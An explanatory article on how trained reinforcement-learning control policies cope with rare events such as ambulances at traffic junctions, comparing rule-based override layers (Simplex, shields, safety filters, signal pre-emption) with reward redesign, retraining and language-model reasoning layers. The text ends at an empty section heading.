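# Handling rare events with a trained control policy: override layers, reward redesign and retraining

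## What happens when a trained policy meets a rare event

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers have used it to run traffic signals, move humanoid robots and decide which server should host a user's computing job. The finished controller, called a policy, can do very well in the conditions it trained on and still fail when something unusual happens, such as when an ambulance reaches the junction, roadworks close a lane or a server goes down.

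Engineers have three broad responses. They can leave the policy unchanged and add a separate component that overrides it, change the score and train again, or keep the score and train on more of the unusual cases. Which of these can work depends on why the policy fails.

### How a policy learns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some *state* and the controller picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state (the *transition*) with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the controller receives a number, the *reward*.

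*ILLM-TSC* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical traffic version. Every five seconds the controller chooses one of four signal phases, each a set of movements that can have green together without conflict. The state holds five readings for each of eight movements: speed, occupancy, two measures of the queue, and whether the movement currently has green. The reward is the negative of the average waiting time. The transition is the change in traffic that follows.

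A policy, written π, is a function from what the controller observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. In current systems it is a neural network, and a large set of numerical weights, θ, fixes its behaviour. Training aims at more than the next reward. Its target is the *return*, which Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write in the standard form:

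$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Because traffic is partly random, training maximises the expected return, an average over everything that might happen:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D,\,\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

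Here R is the reward function and D is the set of situations in training: how many vehicles arrive, where they come from, and how traffic responds to a green light.

During training, the policy runs in a simulator for a few hundred steps while the software records states, actions and rewards. A second network estimates the return to expect from each state. The software then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, making actions that did better than the estimate more probable and those that did worse less probable, and the loop repeats. Nobody has to label the right phase for each moment or supply a model of traffic flow. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) lists not needing a traffic model as one of the method's advantages. Once the engineers stop changing the weights, the policy is called a *frozen policy*.

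### The ambulance on the side road

Take a busy main road crossing a quiet side road. Engineers have trained a signal policy there to keep waiting as low as possible, with every vehicle counting the same. An ambulance comes up the side road while the main road has green. Switching the light would save the ambulance 20 seconds and would hold 12 cars on the main road for 10 seconds each. Leaving discounting aside, which matters little over a few steps, the switch changes the return by

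$$+20 - (12 \times 10) = -100 \text{ vehicle-seconds.}$$

A policy that has learned this reward well will keep the side road on red. Using the average wait instead of the total doesn't change this, because the switch adds 7.7 seconds to the mean wait of the 13 vehicles. The ambulance counts the same as any car in the reward, and it would have to count for more than six cars for the switch to give a better result.

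Simulations show much the same thing. In *ReasonLight*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a signal policy on routine traffic, with average accumulated waiting as the penalty. Its inputs covered flow, occupancy, lane counts and signal status, but did not identify emergency vehicles. At a simulated junction in Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong, emergency vehicles waited 13.22 seconds on average and other vehicles 11.51. At a T-junction in Massy, France, the figures were 12.27 and 10.77. Emergency vehicles therefore got no priority, and in Hong Kong most of their delay was avoidable, since adding an override layer to the same policy cut it to 1.50 seconds. The 13.22-second wait is specific to this policy, though. Three other trained controllers in the same Hong Kong test held emergency vehicles for between 5.17 and 8.14 seconds.

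### Three kinds of rare event

Here, a *rare event* is a situation that the policy has not learned to handle, because training contained too little of it or because the observations or the reward omitted it. These three causes call for different remedies. In 2024, Pang and colleagues separated faulty observations from events missing from the reward. Wibowo and colleagues distinguished five parts of the interaction that can change: the starting situation, the observations, the way the policy's actions are carried out, the dynamics and the reward. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing how policies cope with such changes, has a similar list. The three causes above are enough for choosing a remedy.

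An event is *hidden* when nothing in the observations shows it. If an ambulance and a delivery van at the same spot produce identical readings, the policy has to treat them identically. A better reward does not solve this. Suppose the engineers make an ambulance worth ten cars, and one side-road vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance. Switching for a known ambulance would now be worth 20 × 10 = 200, more than the 120 lost. But the readings are the same for both vehicles, so training uses the average value of switching, 20 × (0.999 + 0.001 × 10), or about 20.2. This is less than the 120 lost, so the light stays red.

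Adding ambulances to the training traffic is no better. They would have to make up more than five in nine of the side-road vehicles before switching paid, and the policy would then switch for every van as well. What a hidden event needs is information. An override layer can bring its own camera. Alternatively the engineers can add an input to the policy, which is of no use until further training has taught the policy what to do with it. (Sometimes the event leaves traces in readings the policy already has, such as cars pulling over. Then it is only partly hidden.)

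Under *shifted conditions*, generally called distribution shift, the policy has its usual inputs, but the readings or the road's response no longer match training. Pang and colleagues (2024) use a simple model of how a poor radio link changes the readings. Each reading has some probability of arriving as zero and otherwise arrives with random noise added, so a lost queue measurement looks like an empty road to the policy.

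A rare event can change how the road responds to a green light. In the ReasonLight experiments, Pang and colleagues blocked one approach at the Hong Kong junction for 50 seconds, so that cars there could not leave even on green. The policy's inputs showed a growing queue, and in training green had always released a queue, so the policy could go on giving green to cars that could not move. The average wait was 20.51 seconds.

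The policy fails here because it learned that a green light gets the queue moving, which is not true when the road is blocked. The reward is still appropriate, since everyone still wants short waits. Training on blocked roads could fix the problem, and so could a layer that recognises the blockage. The policy could not observe the barrier itself, but its inputs included recent flow and signal status. A long green with a full lane and no flow is a clue that further training could in principle teach the policy to use.

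Evidence from Wibowo and colleagues suggests that such a repair would not generalize far. They tested three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world, changing one component at a time, and also reviewed published benchmarks. The ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best under every change. Retraining a policy on blocked roads therefore gives no evidence of how it will handle lost sensor readings.

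A similar failure can occur without any shift, simply because the event is rare in training. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, studied a controller that moves users' computing jobs between servers near the edge of a mobile network. Servers fail with a small probability at each step, 0.01 in their example. The state includes a failure flag and the cost function penalizes failures heavily, so neither the observations nor the objective is at fault. But about 99 steps in 100 include no failure, so the learner can underestimate how much failures matter. The researchers made failures more frequent in the simulator, corrected the calculations for the higher rate, and then deployed the trained policy at the natural failure rate.

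The remaining case is the *unrewarded* event, which is present in the inputs but absent from the objective. Suppose the engineers give the signal policy a flag that reads 1 when an ambulance is on the side road, but keep the old reward. Switching still adds a net 100 vehicle-seconds of delay whether or not the flag is set, so the policy learns to ignore the flag. Training on ten thousand more ambulances would only reinforce this. Engineers can handle this case by changing the objective or by adding a component outside the policy that gives ambulances priority by rule or by judgement.

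| Kind of event | Override layer | Reward redesign | Retraining on more cases, same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Yes, with its own source of information | Only with a new input as well | Only with a new input as well |
| Shifted or scarce | Yes, if it recognises the situation | Rarely, since the objective is usually sound | Yes, for the cases that training includes |
| Unrewarded | Yes, if it gives the event priority | Yes | No |

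The override column may overstate what the layer can do, because each "yes" assumes that the layer detects the event in time and then picks a good action, and neither is guaranteed. A real event can also be of more than one kind. The ambulances in the ReasonLight test were both hidden and unrewarded, so fixing that policy by training would have required both adding an input and changing the reward.

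### Why a new reward means new training

When a frozen policy runs, the controller feeds the current observation through the network and carries out the resulting action. This calculation doesn't use the reward, which was used only to adjust the weights during training. If a city edited the reward function at a junction with a frozen policy so that each ambulance counted as ten cars, the logged scores would change but the lights would behave as before. Reward redesign therefore always includes retraining. Some controllers keep updating their weights in service, and these will respond to an edited reward because they are still being trained.

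A policy that takes its priorities as an input is a partial exception. Its designers keep several objectives separate, rather than combining them into one fixed reward, and give the policy a list of weights that set how much each objective matters at the moment. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training method, which draws new weights for each episode and scores the policy by them, so that a single network learns behaviour for the whole range of weights. In their Tetris demonstration, they changed the weights halfway through a game, from fast drops and combinations to rotation alone, and the policy began rotating pieces much more often without further training. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies the same idea to humanoid robots.

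Raising the weight on an objective does not always raise the return for that objective. De las Heras Molins and colleagues measured this relationship with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. In Tetris, the correlations for all three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In a multiplayer battle game, the objective concerning towers barely responded (0.06), and in Snake, the return for one objective tended to fall as its weight rose (−0.66). Standard performance measures did not reliably expose these failures. An engineer who plans to raise the weight on "ambulance priority" during an emergency would want to test the effect beforehand.

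Traffic researchers have built versions for emergency vehicles. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, note that most learned signal controllers fix their objectives during training. Theirs takes a list of 16 zeros and ones, one for each pairing of an entry road with an exit road, where a 1 marks a movement that needs emergency priority. A language model fills in the list from an operator's written instruction, and the policy then chooses the phase. Su, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, use a single number, the requested return, which a dispatcher can change to ask for more or less urgency. Their network learned to produce actions that fit the request from 5,000 recorded simulator episodes. Moving the request from one end of its range to the other raised the emergency vehicle's travel time from 72.4 to 138.2 seconds and cut the delay to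 other traffic from 16.8 to 5.4 seconds per vehicle. The direction of that trade-off is more believable than the exact times, because by the paper's own account a route of average length takes at least 120 seconds in free-flowing traffic, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 72.4.

A reward cannot change a frozen policy. Payra and colleagues anticipated ambulances, so they included emergency lists in the training data and rewarded the controller for obeying them. Their controller also keeps learning after deployment. Operators can use an input like the emergency list to choose among priorities that training covered, but they cannot pass that choice to a policy that lacks such an input.

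### What each response changes

The three responses can be defined by their effect on the expression for J(θ), since two of them change part of it and the third does not.

An *override layer* is a separate component that can replace or alter the policy's proposed phase before the signal acts on it, without changing the policy's weights. The layer takes over when a test, called its *gate*, is met. In the ambulance example, the policy proposes green for the main road, the gate detects an ambulance, and the layer gives green to the side road.

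*Reward redesign* changes the objective, R. The engineers add an ambulance term or change the weight of an existing term, then train the policy until its parameters reflect the new objective. The resulting frozen policy would choose the side road at the junction by itself, provided its inputs show the ambulance.

*Retraining* keeps the reward R and changes D, the experience the policy is trained on. Engineers add more blocked roads, failed sensors or server outages, then either train from scratch or continue from the existing weights (fine-tuning). In the ambulance example, retraining leaves the light red because the reward counts every vehicle the same. It would be the natural choice if the reward already favoured ambulances but the training experience had included too few of them for the policy to learn from.

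Two measurements apply to all three. *Event performance* is how well the whole system does during the rare event, and *ordinary performance* is how well it does the rest of the time. A controller that kept the side road's light green all day would have excellent event performance for this ambulance but poor ordinary performance, because it would hold up main-road traffic even when no ambulance was coming.

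## The case for an override layer built on fixed rules or safety proofs

Nobody can work out from a neural network's weights what it will do in every situation, but a component that compares a distance with a limit, or prevents two conflicting approaches from getting a green light at the same time, can be small enough to check completely. Many control engineers therefore keep the tested policy for its performance in ordinary conditions and put a simpler, checkable component above it that intervenes only when necessary.

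*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any. If it finishes on time, a checker confirms the order in one pass through the output. If it misses the deadline or its output fails the check, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorted the list in its place.

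A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command was correct. Sha instead checks where the command leads. The layer rejects any command that might take the system to a state from which the simple controller could not recover, and it lets all other commands through, even bad ones.

### Simplex, step by step

The standard form of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which came out of industrial computing. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that never adopted a proven process improvement, because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped the plant. A majority vote among several copies of the new code would not have helped, since every copy would have the same bug. Sha and colleagues proposed pairing controllers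 that work differently but meet the same safety requirements.

Simplex combines a complex controller (which can be a frozen policy) with a simple backup controller and a decision module that chooses between them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the check that the decision module runs in one version of Simplex.

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module uses a model of the system to predict the state after one control interval under that command.
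3. It then tests whether the backup controller, taking over from that state, could keep the system safe from there on.
4. If so, the proposed command goes ahead. If not, the backup controller's command replaces it.

A car heading for a wall at speed *v*, with brakes that can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs v²/2 metres to stop. At 4 m/s, that is 8 metres, so a car 5 metres from the wall will hit it even if it brakes immediately. The decision module has to keep the car in *recoverable* states, those from which it can still stop in time, which are fewer than the states in which it has not yet crashed.

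The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the module accepts a command, it has already checked that the command leads to another recoverable state. If it rejects the command, the backup controller takes over, and by definition it can keep the system safe from the current state. The system therefore stays recoverable at every step, however the policy chooses its commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. A city could retrain its signal policy every month and keep the same proof.

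The module also has to decide when to hand control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists this as one of the module's two duties and has it return control once the system is safe and stable. Some designs return control as soon as the danger test no longer detects danger, while others wait for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or a human operator's approval.

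Proving in advance that the backup controller is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. The backup controller proposes a complete recovery path, which the override layer checks before relying on it. If a new path fails the check, the system can still follow the last one that passed. This lets engineers use a neural network even as the backup controller.

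### Ground collision avoidance in aircraft

In aviation, such layers are generally called *run-time assurance*. The approach appeals partly because testing alone can't show that a system meets the industry's standards. Commercial aviation requires the worst failures to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence by flying would take roughly three billion hours without such a failure.

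The best-known deployed case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, where the "complex controller" is the pilot. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5g. If that path, with a safety buffer, meets the stored terrain profile, the system flies the manoeuvre. It stops once the aircraft will clear the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues write that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

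In the undated page *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), another developer, has published a count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. These counts leave out any crash that the system failed to prevent. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, so the benefit is large even if the 98% is too high.

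The designers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system can only prevent collisions if pilots leave it on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. A 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at their own limit of comfort, to find out when an intervention would feel justified. The designers then chose not to count an activation as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a supporting subsystem has failed.

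### Shields

Auto GCAS guards against one kind of crash with one manoeuvre. A *shield* is an override layer that software derives from a formal specification, a set of rules written in logic about what must never happen or must always happen in time. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) distinguish shields, which work on a simplified version of the system with finitely many states, from safety filters, which work on the original states, which are often continuous.

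Suppose a traffic signal makes a decision every five seconds, and a rule says that a side road must have green within 15 seconds of a detector reporting an ambulance there. Pedestrians need ten seconds to finish crossing before the side road can have green. The software works backwards from failure. It marks the state where the main road is still green after 15 seconds as bad. It does the same for the state where the main road is still green after ten seconds, because a change begun then would finish at 20 seconds. At five seconds, the only way to meet the rule is to begin the change at once. The shield therefore leaves the policy free to choose when the ambulance is first detected, but blocks it from keeping the main road green at the next decision.

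With more states, the search becomes a game against the environment. The software marks every state from which some sequence of outside events could force a failure, then produces a table of the actions permitted in each state. The number of states grows quickly with every extra vehicle or timer, so the abstraction has to be coarse.

### Filters that make the smallest change

Simplex swaps one controller for another, which can be abrupt. A *safety filter* can instead look for the action closest to the policy's proposal that still leaves a safe way to continue. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, who tried theirs on a small drone, describe a predictive version. If the filter corrects only the next action, the problem it solves at each step is

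$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \lVert u_0 - \pi(x) \rVert^2$$

subject to

$$X_0 = \{x\}, \qquad X_{i+1} \supseteq \{\bar f(z,u_i) + w \;:\; z \in X_i,\; w \in W\},$$

$$X_i \subseteq X_c, \qquad u_i \in U_c, \qquad X_H \subseteq X_{\text{term}}.$$

Here *x* is the current state, π(x) is the action the policy proposes, and u₀ to u_{H−1} are the planned actions for the next *H* steps. The first line keeps u₀ as close as possible to π(x). The other lines require every state the system might pass through (the sets Xᵢ) to be within the permitted states X_c, and every action to be one the machine can perform (U_c). The plan must also end in X_term, a set of states, such as a car being at rest, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter carries out u₀, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again at the next step.

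The filter requires engineers to supply a model, $\bar f$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a bound, *W*, on how far that prediction can be wrong. They also need to know X_term. Reinforcement learning can work without any of these, and adding a filter removes that convenience. At a traffic signal, where the action is a choice among a few phases, the "smallest change" usually means keeping the policy's phase if it is permitted and otherwise using the best permitted alternative.

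Another kind of filter, built on a *control barrier function*, replaces the plan with a formula for the safety margin. For the car at distance *d* from the wall, the margin can be h = 2d − v², which is positive as long as the car can still stop. The filter allows only accelerations *u* for which the margin does not shrink too fast. If it may shrink by at most half its current value per second, the condition is

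$$-2v(1+u) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u \le \frac{h}{4v} - 1.$$

When the car is travelling at 4 m/s and is 24 metres from the wall, this permits any acceleration up to the car's limit of 1 m/s². At the same speed, the car must brake at 0.25 m/s² or harder at 14 metres, and fully at 8 metres. A Simplex layer would have let the policy accelerate until almost the last moment and then braked fully.

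Oh and colleagues define a *perfect* filter as one that never lets the system leave the largest possible safe set and never changes an action that was already safe. Real filters are usually more cautious, because computing the largest safe set is hard for any complicated system.

### Supervisors that reason from norms

Some requirements are easier to write as norms than as distances. Neufeld and colleagues built a *normative supervisor* for an agent trained to play Pac-Man. The supervisor combines a list of obligations and prohibitions with the current game state, then uses a theorem prover to check which moves comply. The norms can contradict what the agent learned. For example, in the version of the game in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), eating a scared ghost earns 200 points, but the norms require Pac-Man to be "benevolent".

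The supervisor's logic is *defeasible*, meaning that a rule states what typically holds and a stronger rule can defeat it. At the junction, an engineer might write three rules:

- Keep the main road's green to its schedule.
- If an ambulance is waiting on the side road, give that road green.
- If a pedestrian is on the crossing, do not release traffic across it.

The engineer then ranks the third rule above the second and the second above the first. If an ambulance is waiting and the crossing is clear, the second rule defeats the first and the side road gets green. If someone is still on the crossing, the third rule defeats the second and the ambulance waits. If two conflicting rules had no ranking, neither conclusion would follow, and the engineer would have to choose between them.

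*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor with a different method, treating norms as constraints that the program can violate for a penalty. The program searches for the outcome with the lowest total penalty, so it has an answer even when no move satisfies every norm. The tests used an agent trained on 250 games and evaluated under supervision on 1,000. They included a "vegan" Pac-Man, who may not eat any ghosts, and a "vegetarian" one, who may not eat the blue ghost. Forbidding Pac-Man to eat ghosts was not enough, because a ghost could move into him while he stood still. The rule-writers added a ban on stopping when that could happen, but he could still eat a ghost.

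The same ranking problem arises in aircraft systems. Hobbs and colleagues describe a network of separate safety monitors that deals with the most critical threat first, as a human pilot would. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, the network will avoid the ground, even if the aircraft then crosses the boundary. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it would need far more resources.

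### Emergency-vehicle pre-emption

Traffic engineers built overrides into signals long before trained policies controlled them. In *signal pre-emption*, an approaching ambulance or fire engine identifies itself by a coded flashing light or a radio message. The signal controller finishes the yellow and any pedestrian clearance that safety requires, then gives the vehicle's approach a green light. It holds the green until the vehicle has passed and then returns to its normal plan. Engineers also rank these requests, so an approaching train at a nearby railway crossing normally takes precedence over an ambulance.

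The same rule works above a trained policy without any retraining. It supplies its own detector and its own priority, so it covers an ambulance that is both hidden and unrewarded. The ambulance saves most of the time it would have spent at a red light and in the queue there. Other drivers pay for it, and a simple queue calculation shows how the bill depends on traffic. Suppose the main road would otherwise have stayed green, and pre-emption stops it for *r* seconds. Cars arrive at a rate *q* and can leave a queue at a rate *s*. After the green returns, the queue takes qr/(s − q) seconds to clear, and the total delay is

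$$D = \frac{q\,s\,r^2}{2(s-q)}.$$

Suppose the stop lasts 30 seconds, after which one car can leave the queue every two seconds. If a car arrives every five seconds, the queue clears in 20 seconds and the total delay is 150 vehicle-seconds. If a car arrives every 2.5 seconds, the queue takes two minutes to clear and the total delay is 900 vehicle-seconds, so doubling the traffic multiplies the delay by six. A second ambulance within those two minutes would add to the queue remaining from the first.

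Recovery can take longer on a road where engineers have timed the signals so that a group of cars meets successive green lights. Pre-emption puts the junction out of step with its neighbours. The controller then has to lengthen or shorten its phases, often over several cycles, to get back into step. In the meantime, cars may meet extra red lights at the next junction.

### Where the guarantee stops

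A proof about an override layer covers only the failures that someone has specified, and it applies only if the real system behaves like the model. For example, signal cabinets commonly contain a monitor that switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting approaches show green together. The monitor protects very well against that fault, but it doesn't help an ambulance stuck at a red light, because the red light isn't a fault. Pre-emption helps the ambulance, but not the blocked approach in the ReasonLight experiments. When an event falls outside the specification, the layer doesn't intervene and the trained policy stays in control.

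This objection is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the designers have to foresee the failure but not its cause. Auto GCAS works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, because it checks the aircraft's path against the ground. Where every bad outcome is a collision, a short specification can cover many unforeseen causes. Traffic control is harder to specify, since whether a long red light is a failure depends on who is waiting. Even the shield's rule about green within 15 seconds guarantees only the green light, so an ambulance behind a broken-down lorry would still be stuck.

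The model can also fail. Suppose ice halves the car's braking to 0.5 m/s², but the filter still uses the dry-road figure. At 4 m/s the car now needs 16 metres to stop. At 14 metres the filter still calculates a comfortable margin and requires only gentle braking, although a crash is already certain. Hobbs and colleagues state that a safety guarantee is invalid when the real system departs significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for ice by always assuming the weaker brakes, but every such allowance reduces ordinary performance. In this case, the car would have to keep 16 metres clear even on dry roads.

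The layer itself also has to keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the backup controller or the decision module leaves the system unprotected. Faulty sensing is a similar problem, because a decision module that receives a wrong position will check the wrong state. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach to perception, where a trained component and a safety component cooperate. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding run-time assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements, because the layer adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for attackers.

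## The case for an override layer that reasons with a language model

Signal pre-emption handles ambulances well because engineers knew that ambulances would come. Many other events are harder to list in advance, such as a lorry shedding its load, a burst pipe flooding an exit or a procession crossing the road. A junction with four approaches and 20 kinds of incident has 80 possible incidents and 3,160 possible pairs. Two rules that work separately may conflict when both apply. Reward redesign has a similar difficulty because each event needs its own reward term, a suitable weight and enough simulated examples for the policy to learn from.

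A *reasoning layer* is an override layer that uses a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text, and is meant to handle events that are not on the list. The training text covers fire engines, road closures and broken sensors, and a good deal about how people respond to them. Proponents argue that the model can apply this general knowledge to an event that nobody prepared it for. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *LLM-Assisted Light*. They pointed out that a reward function may leave out infrequent but critical events, such as an ambulance or a blocked road, and proposed using a language model's "common sense" to fill the gap.

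The argument for using a language model is most persuasive in tasks such as traffic control, where failure is hard to define as a fixed limit, because people usually use words to express judgements about who should wait.

Nobody can prove that a language model will choose well. It also takes seconds to answer, where a small policy takes milliseconds, and it sometimes states falsehoods confidently (hallucinations). Designers therefore limit what it controls. The model may replace the policy's action, choose which of several controllers acts, or only adjust the settings of a conventional controller.

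### Replacing the policy's action

LLM-Assisted Light uses GPT-4 Turbo, with no extra training on traffic, to make each decision. The model calls small programs, or tools, which return the junction's layout, the queues and the current phase. One tool reports unusual situations such as a crash. Another returns the phase that a trained policy, UniTSA, would choose. The model can accept or overrule that proposal when it selects a phase, and it explains its choice.

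In one example, a sensor reported that traffic filled −100% of a lane, which is impossible. UniTSA proposed green for two left turns. The language model treated the reading as a fault. Because straight-ahead traffic from the opposite side filled 62.87% of its lanes, it inferred that a long queue might also be waiting behind the broken sensor. It gave green to both straight-ahead movements and recommended sending someone to inspect the site. A one-line rule could have rejected the negative number, but guessing the missing queue from the opposite traffic is closer to the kind of reasoning proponents want from a language model.

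Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the system in a simulation of 18 junctions in Shanghai, with three kinds of event. Emergency vehicles made up 1% of traffic in the first test, roadblocks lasted for 10% of the time in the second, and sensors had a 10% chance of failing in the third. Compared with UniTSA alone:

- Emergency vehicles waited 17.5 seconds instead of 98.6, while average travel time for all traffic rose by 3.4%.
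- With roadblocks, average travel time fell from 467.3 to 435.7 seconds.
- With failing sensors, the average wait fell from 103.0 to 82.6 seconds. That is a cut of 19.8%. (The paper's headline figure of 20.4% is the difference in seconds.)

The cost to ordinary traffic was higher at a single four-way junction, where the average wait in the ambulance test rose by about 16%.

The roadblock and sensor results support the argument better than the ambulance result does, since a pre-emption rule would not have helped with either. However, they don't isolate the effect of the language model's reasoning. In the published roadblock example, a tool told the model that a crash had closed an exit, and the model ruled out the two phases that sent cars towards that exit. UniTSA works from traffic measurements and had no such report. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra information,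 and a policy trained with the same input might have achieved part of that improvement.

The paper acknowledges that repeated calls to the language model delay every decision and that written summaries of traffic leave out things a camera would show. These two weaknesses shaped the next design.

### Choosing which controller acts

*VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) returns ordinary control to the trained policy and uses the language model only when something unusual appears. The team built a simulator that renders camera images of the junction, and the controller uses these images as follows.

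1. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes a description of each approach, covering its lanes, its congestion and any emergency vehicle.
2. A language model reads the descriptions and selects a branch. This step is the gate.
3. In routine traffic, the trained policy picks the phase from recent flow, occupancy and signal readings. Its reward is the negative of the average queue length.
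4. If there is an emergency vehicle or another unusual condition, three language-model agents take over, each with its own instructions. The first regroups the descriptions by signal phase, because one phase may serve several approaches. The second picks a phase and gives a reason. The third checks that the phase is one the signal currently permits.
5. If the choice still fails the check after a set number of attempts, the policy's phase goes ahead instead.

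The last two steps limit the damage from a hallucination. The language model can still give green to the wrong road, but it cannot create a phase that lets conflicting traffic meet.

The researchers tested VLMLight on three simulated copies of real junctions: a large crossroads in Songdo, South Korea, and the Hong Kong and Massy junctions from the ReasonLight experiments. They trained the policy on the first 20 minutes of each junction's 30 minutes of recorded traffic and tested the whole system on the last 10. The table compares it with IntelliLight, an existing trained controller that had the best or nearly the best travel time at all three sites.

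| Junction | Travel time, all traffic (s): IntelliLight → VLMLight | Travel time, emergency vehicles (s): IntelliLight → VLMLight |
|---|---|---|
| Songdo | 87.12 → 87.14 | 70.00 → 49.88 |
| Hong Kong | 38.07 → 39.80 | 33.17 → 13.50 |
| Massy | 57.73 → 60.84 | 54.80 → 45.40 |

At Songdo, the time emergency vehicles spent standing still fell from about 22.0 seconds under the best trained controllers to 7.48 seconds, with little effect on ordinary traffic.

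Wang and colleagues (2025) state that ordinary travel time rose by less than 1% at every site, but in their own figures it rose by 4.5% in Hong Kong and 5.4% at Massy. The average wait in Hong Kong rose by 15%, from 10.28 to 11.85 seconds. They also report that emergency travel times fell by more than 60% everywhere, but the reductions in their table range from 17% to 59%.

The half-hour of Hong Kong traffic contained 8,745 vehicles, 17 of them emergency vehicles. If the test averages held throughout, VLMLight would save the emergency vehicles a total of about 330 seconds and delay the other vehicles by a total of about 15,100 seconds, or roughly 45 seconds of delay for each second saved. A city might well accept that trade-off, but it should know how much delay is involved.

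The override may not cause all of the extra delay. The comparison includes five other trained controllers but not VLMLight's own policy without the override, so a slightly weaker policy could explain some of the difference. The emergency figures are also based on very few vehicles. Songdo had 22 emergency vehicles in the full half-hour and Massy had seven, and only the last ten minutes were used for the test.

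A bigger gap is that the experiment provides little evidence about events that VLMLight's instructions don't list, which are the reason for using a language model. The instructions name ambulances, police cars and fire engines, and none of the trained controllers could identify an ambulance. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of detecting a listed kind of vehicle and giving it priority. An ordinary pre-emption rule would also have given the ambulance a green light, but the comparison doesn't include one.

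One comparison supports keeping the trained policy. When the language model chose every phase from the image descriptions, without the policy or separate agents, emergency vehicles at Songdo waited 11.05 seconds, about half as long as under the trained controllers. But average travel time for all traffic rose to 105.48 seconds.

#### Time and eyesight

A full round of reasoning at Songdo took 11.48 seconds on a server with five high-end graphics processors. Describing the images took 5.12 seconds, selecting the branch 0.75, and running the three agents 5.61. Each phase has at least ten seconds of green and three of yellow, so the system can work out the next phase while the current one runs, with about 1.5 seconds to spare. By the time the new phase begins, the images are more than 11 seconds old, and a vehicle moving at the simulation's average speed of 10 m/s has travelled about 115 metres.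 Image description and branch selection also run before every routine decision, so even the "fast" branch cannot act for almost six seconds.

Replacing parts of the system showed that recognising emergency vehicles is harder than deciding how to respond to them. A smaller vision model from the same family raised emergency travel time at Songdo from 49.88 to 76.13 seconds, which is worse than IntelliLight with no emergency system. Wang and colleagues (2025) think that the smaller model missed some emergency vehicles and mistook ordinary ones for them, which would explain why other traffic slowed down too. Smaller language models made much less difference. One about a tenth of the size raised emergency travel time only to 51.85 seconds, because deciding to let an ambulance through takes little general knowledge once the system has found it.

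### Changing a controller's settings

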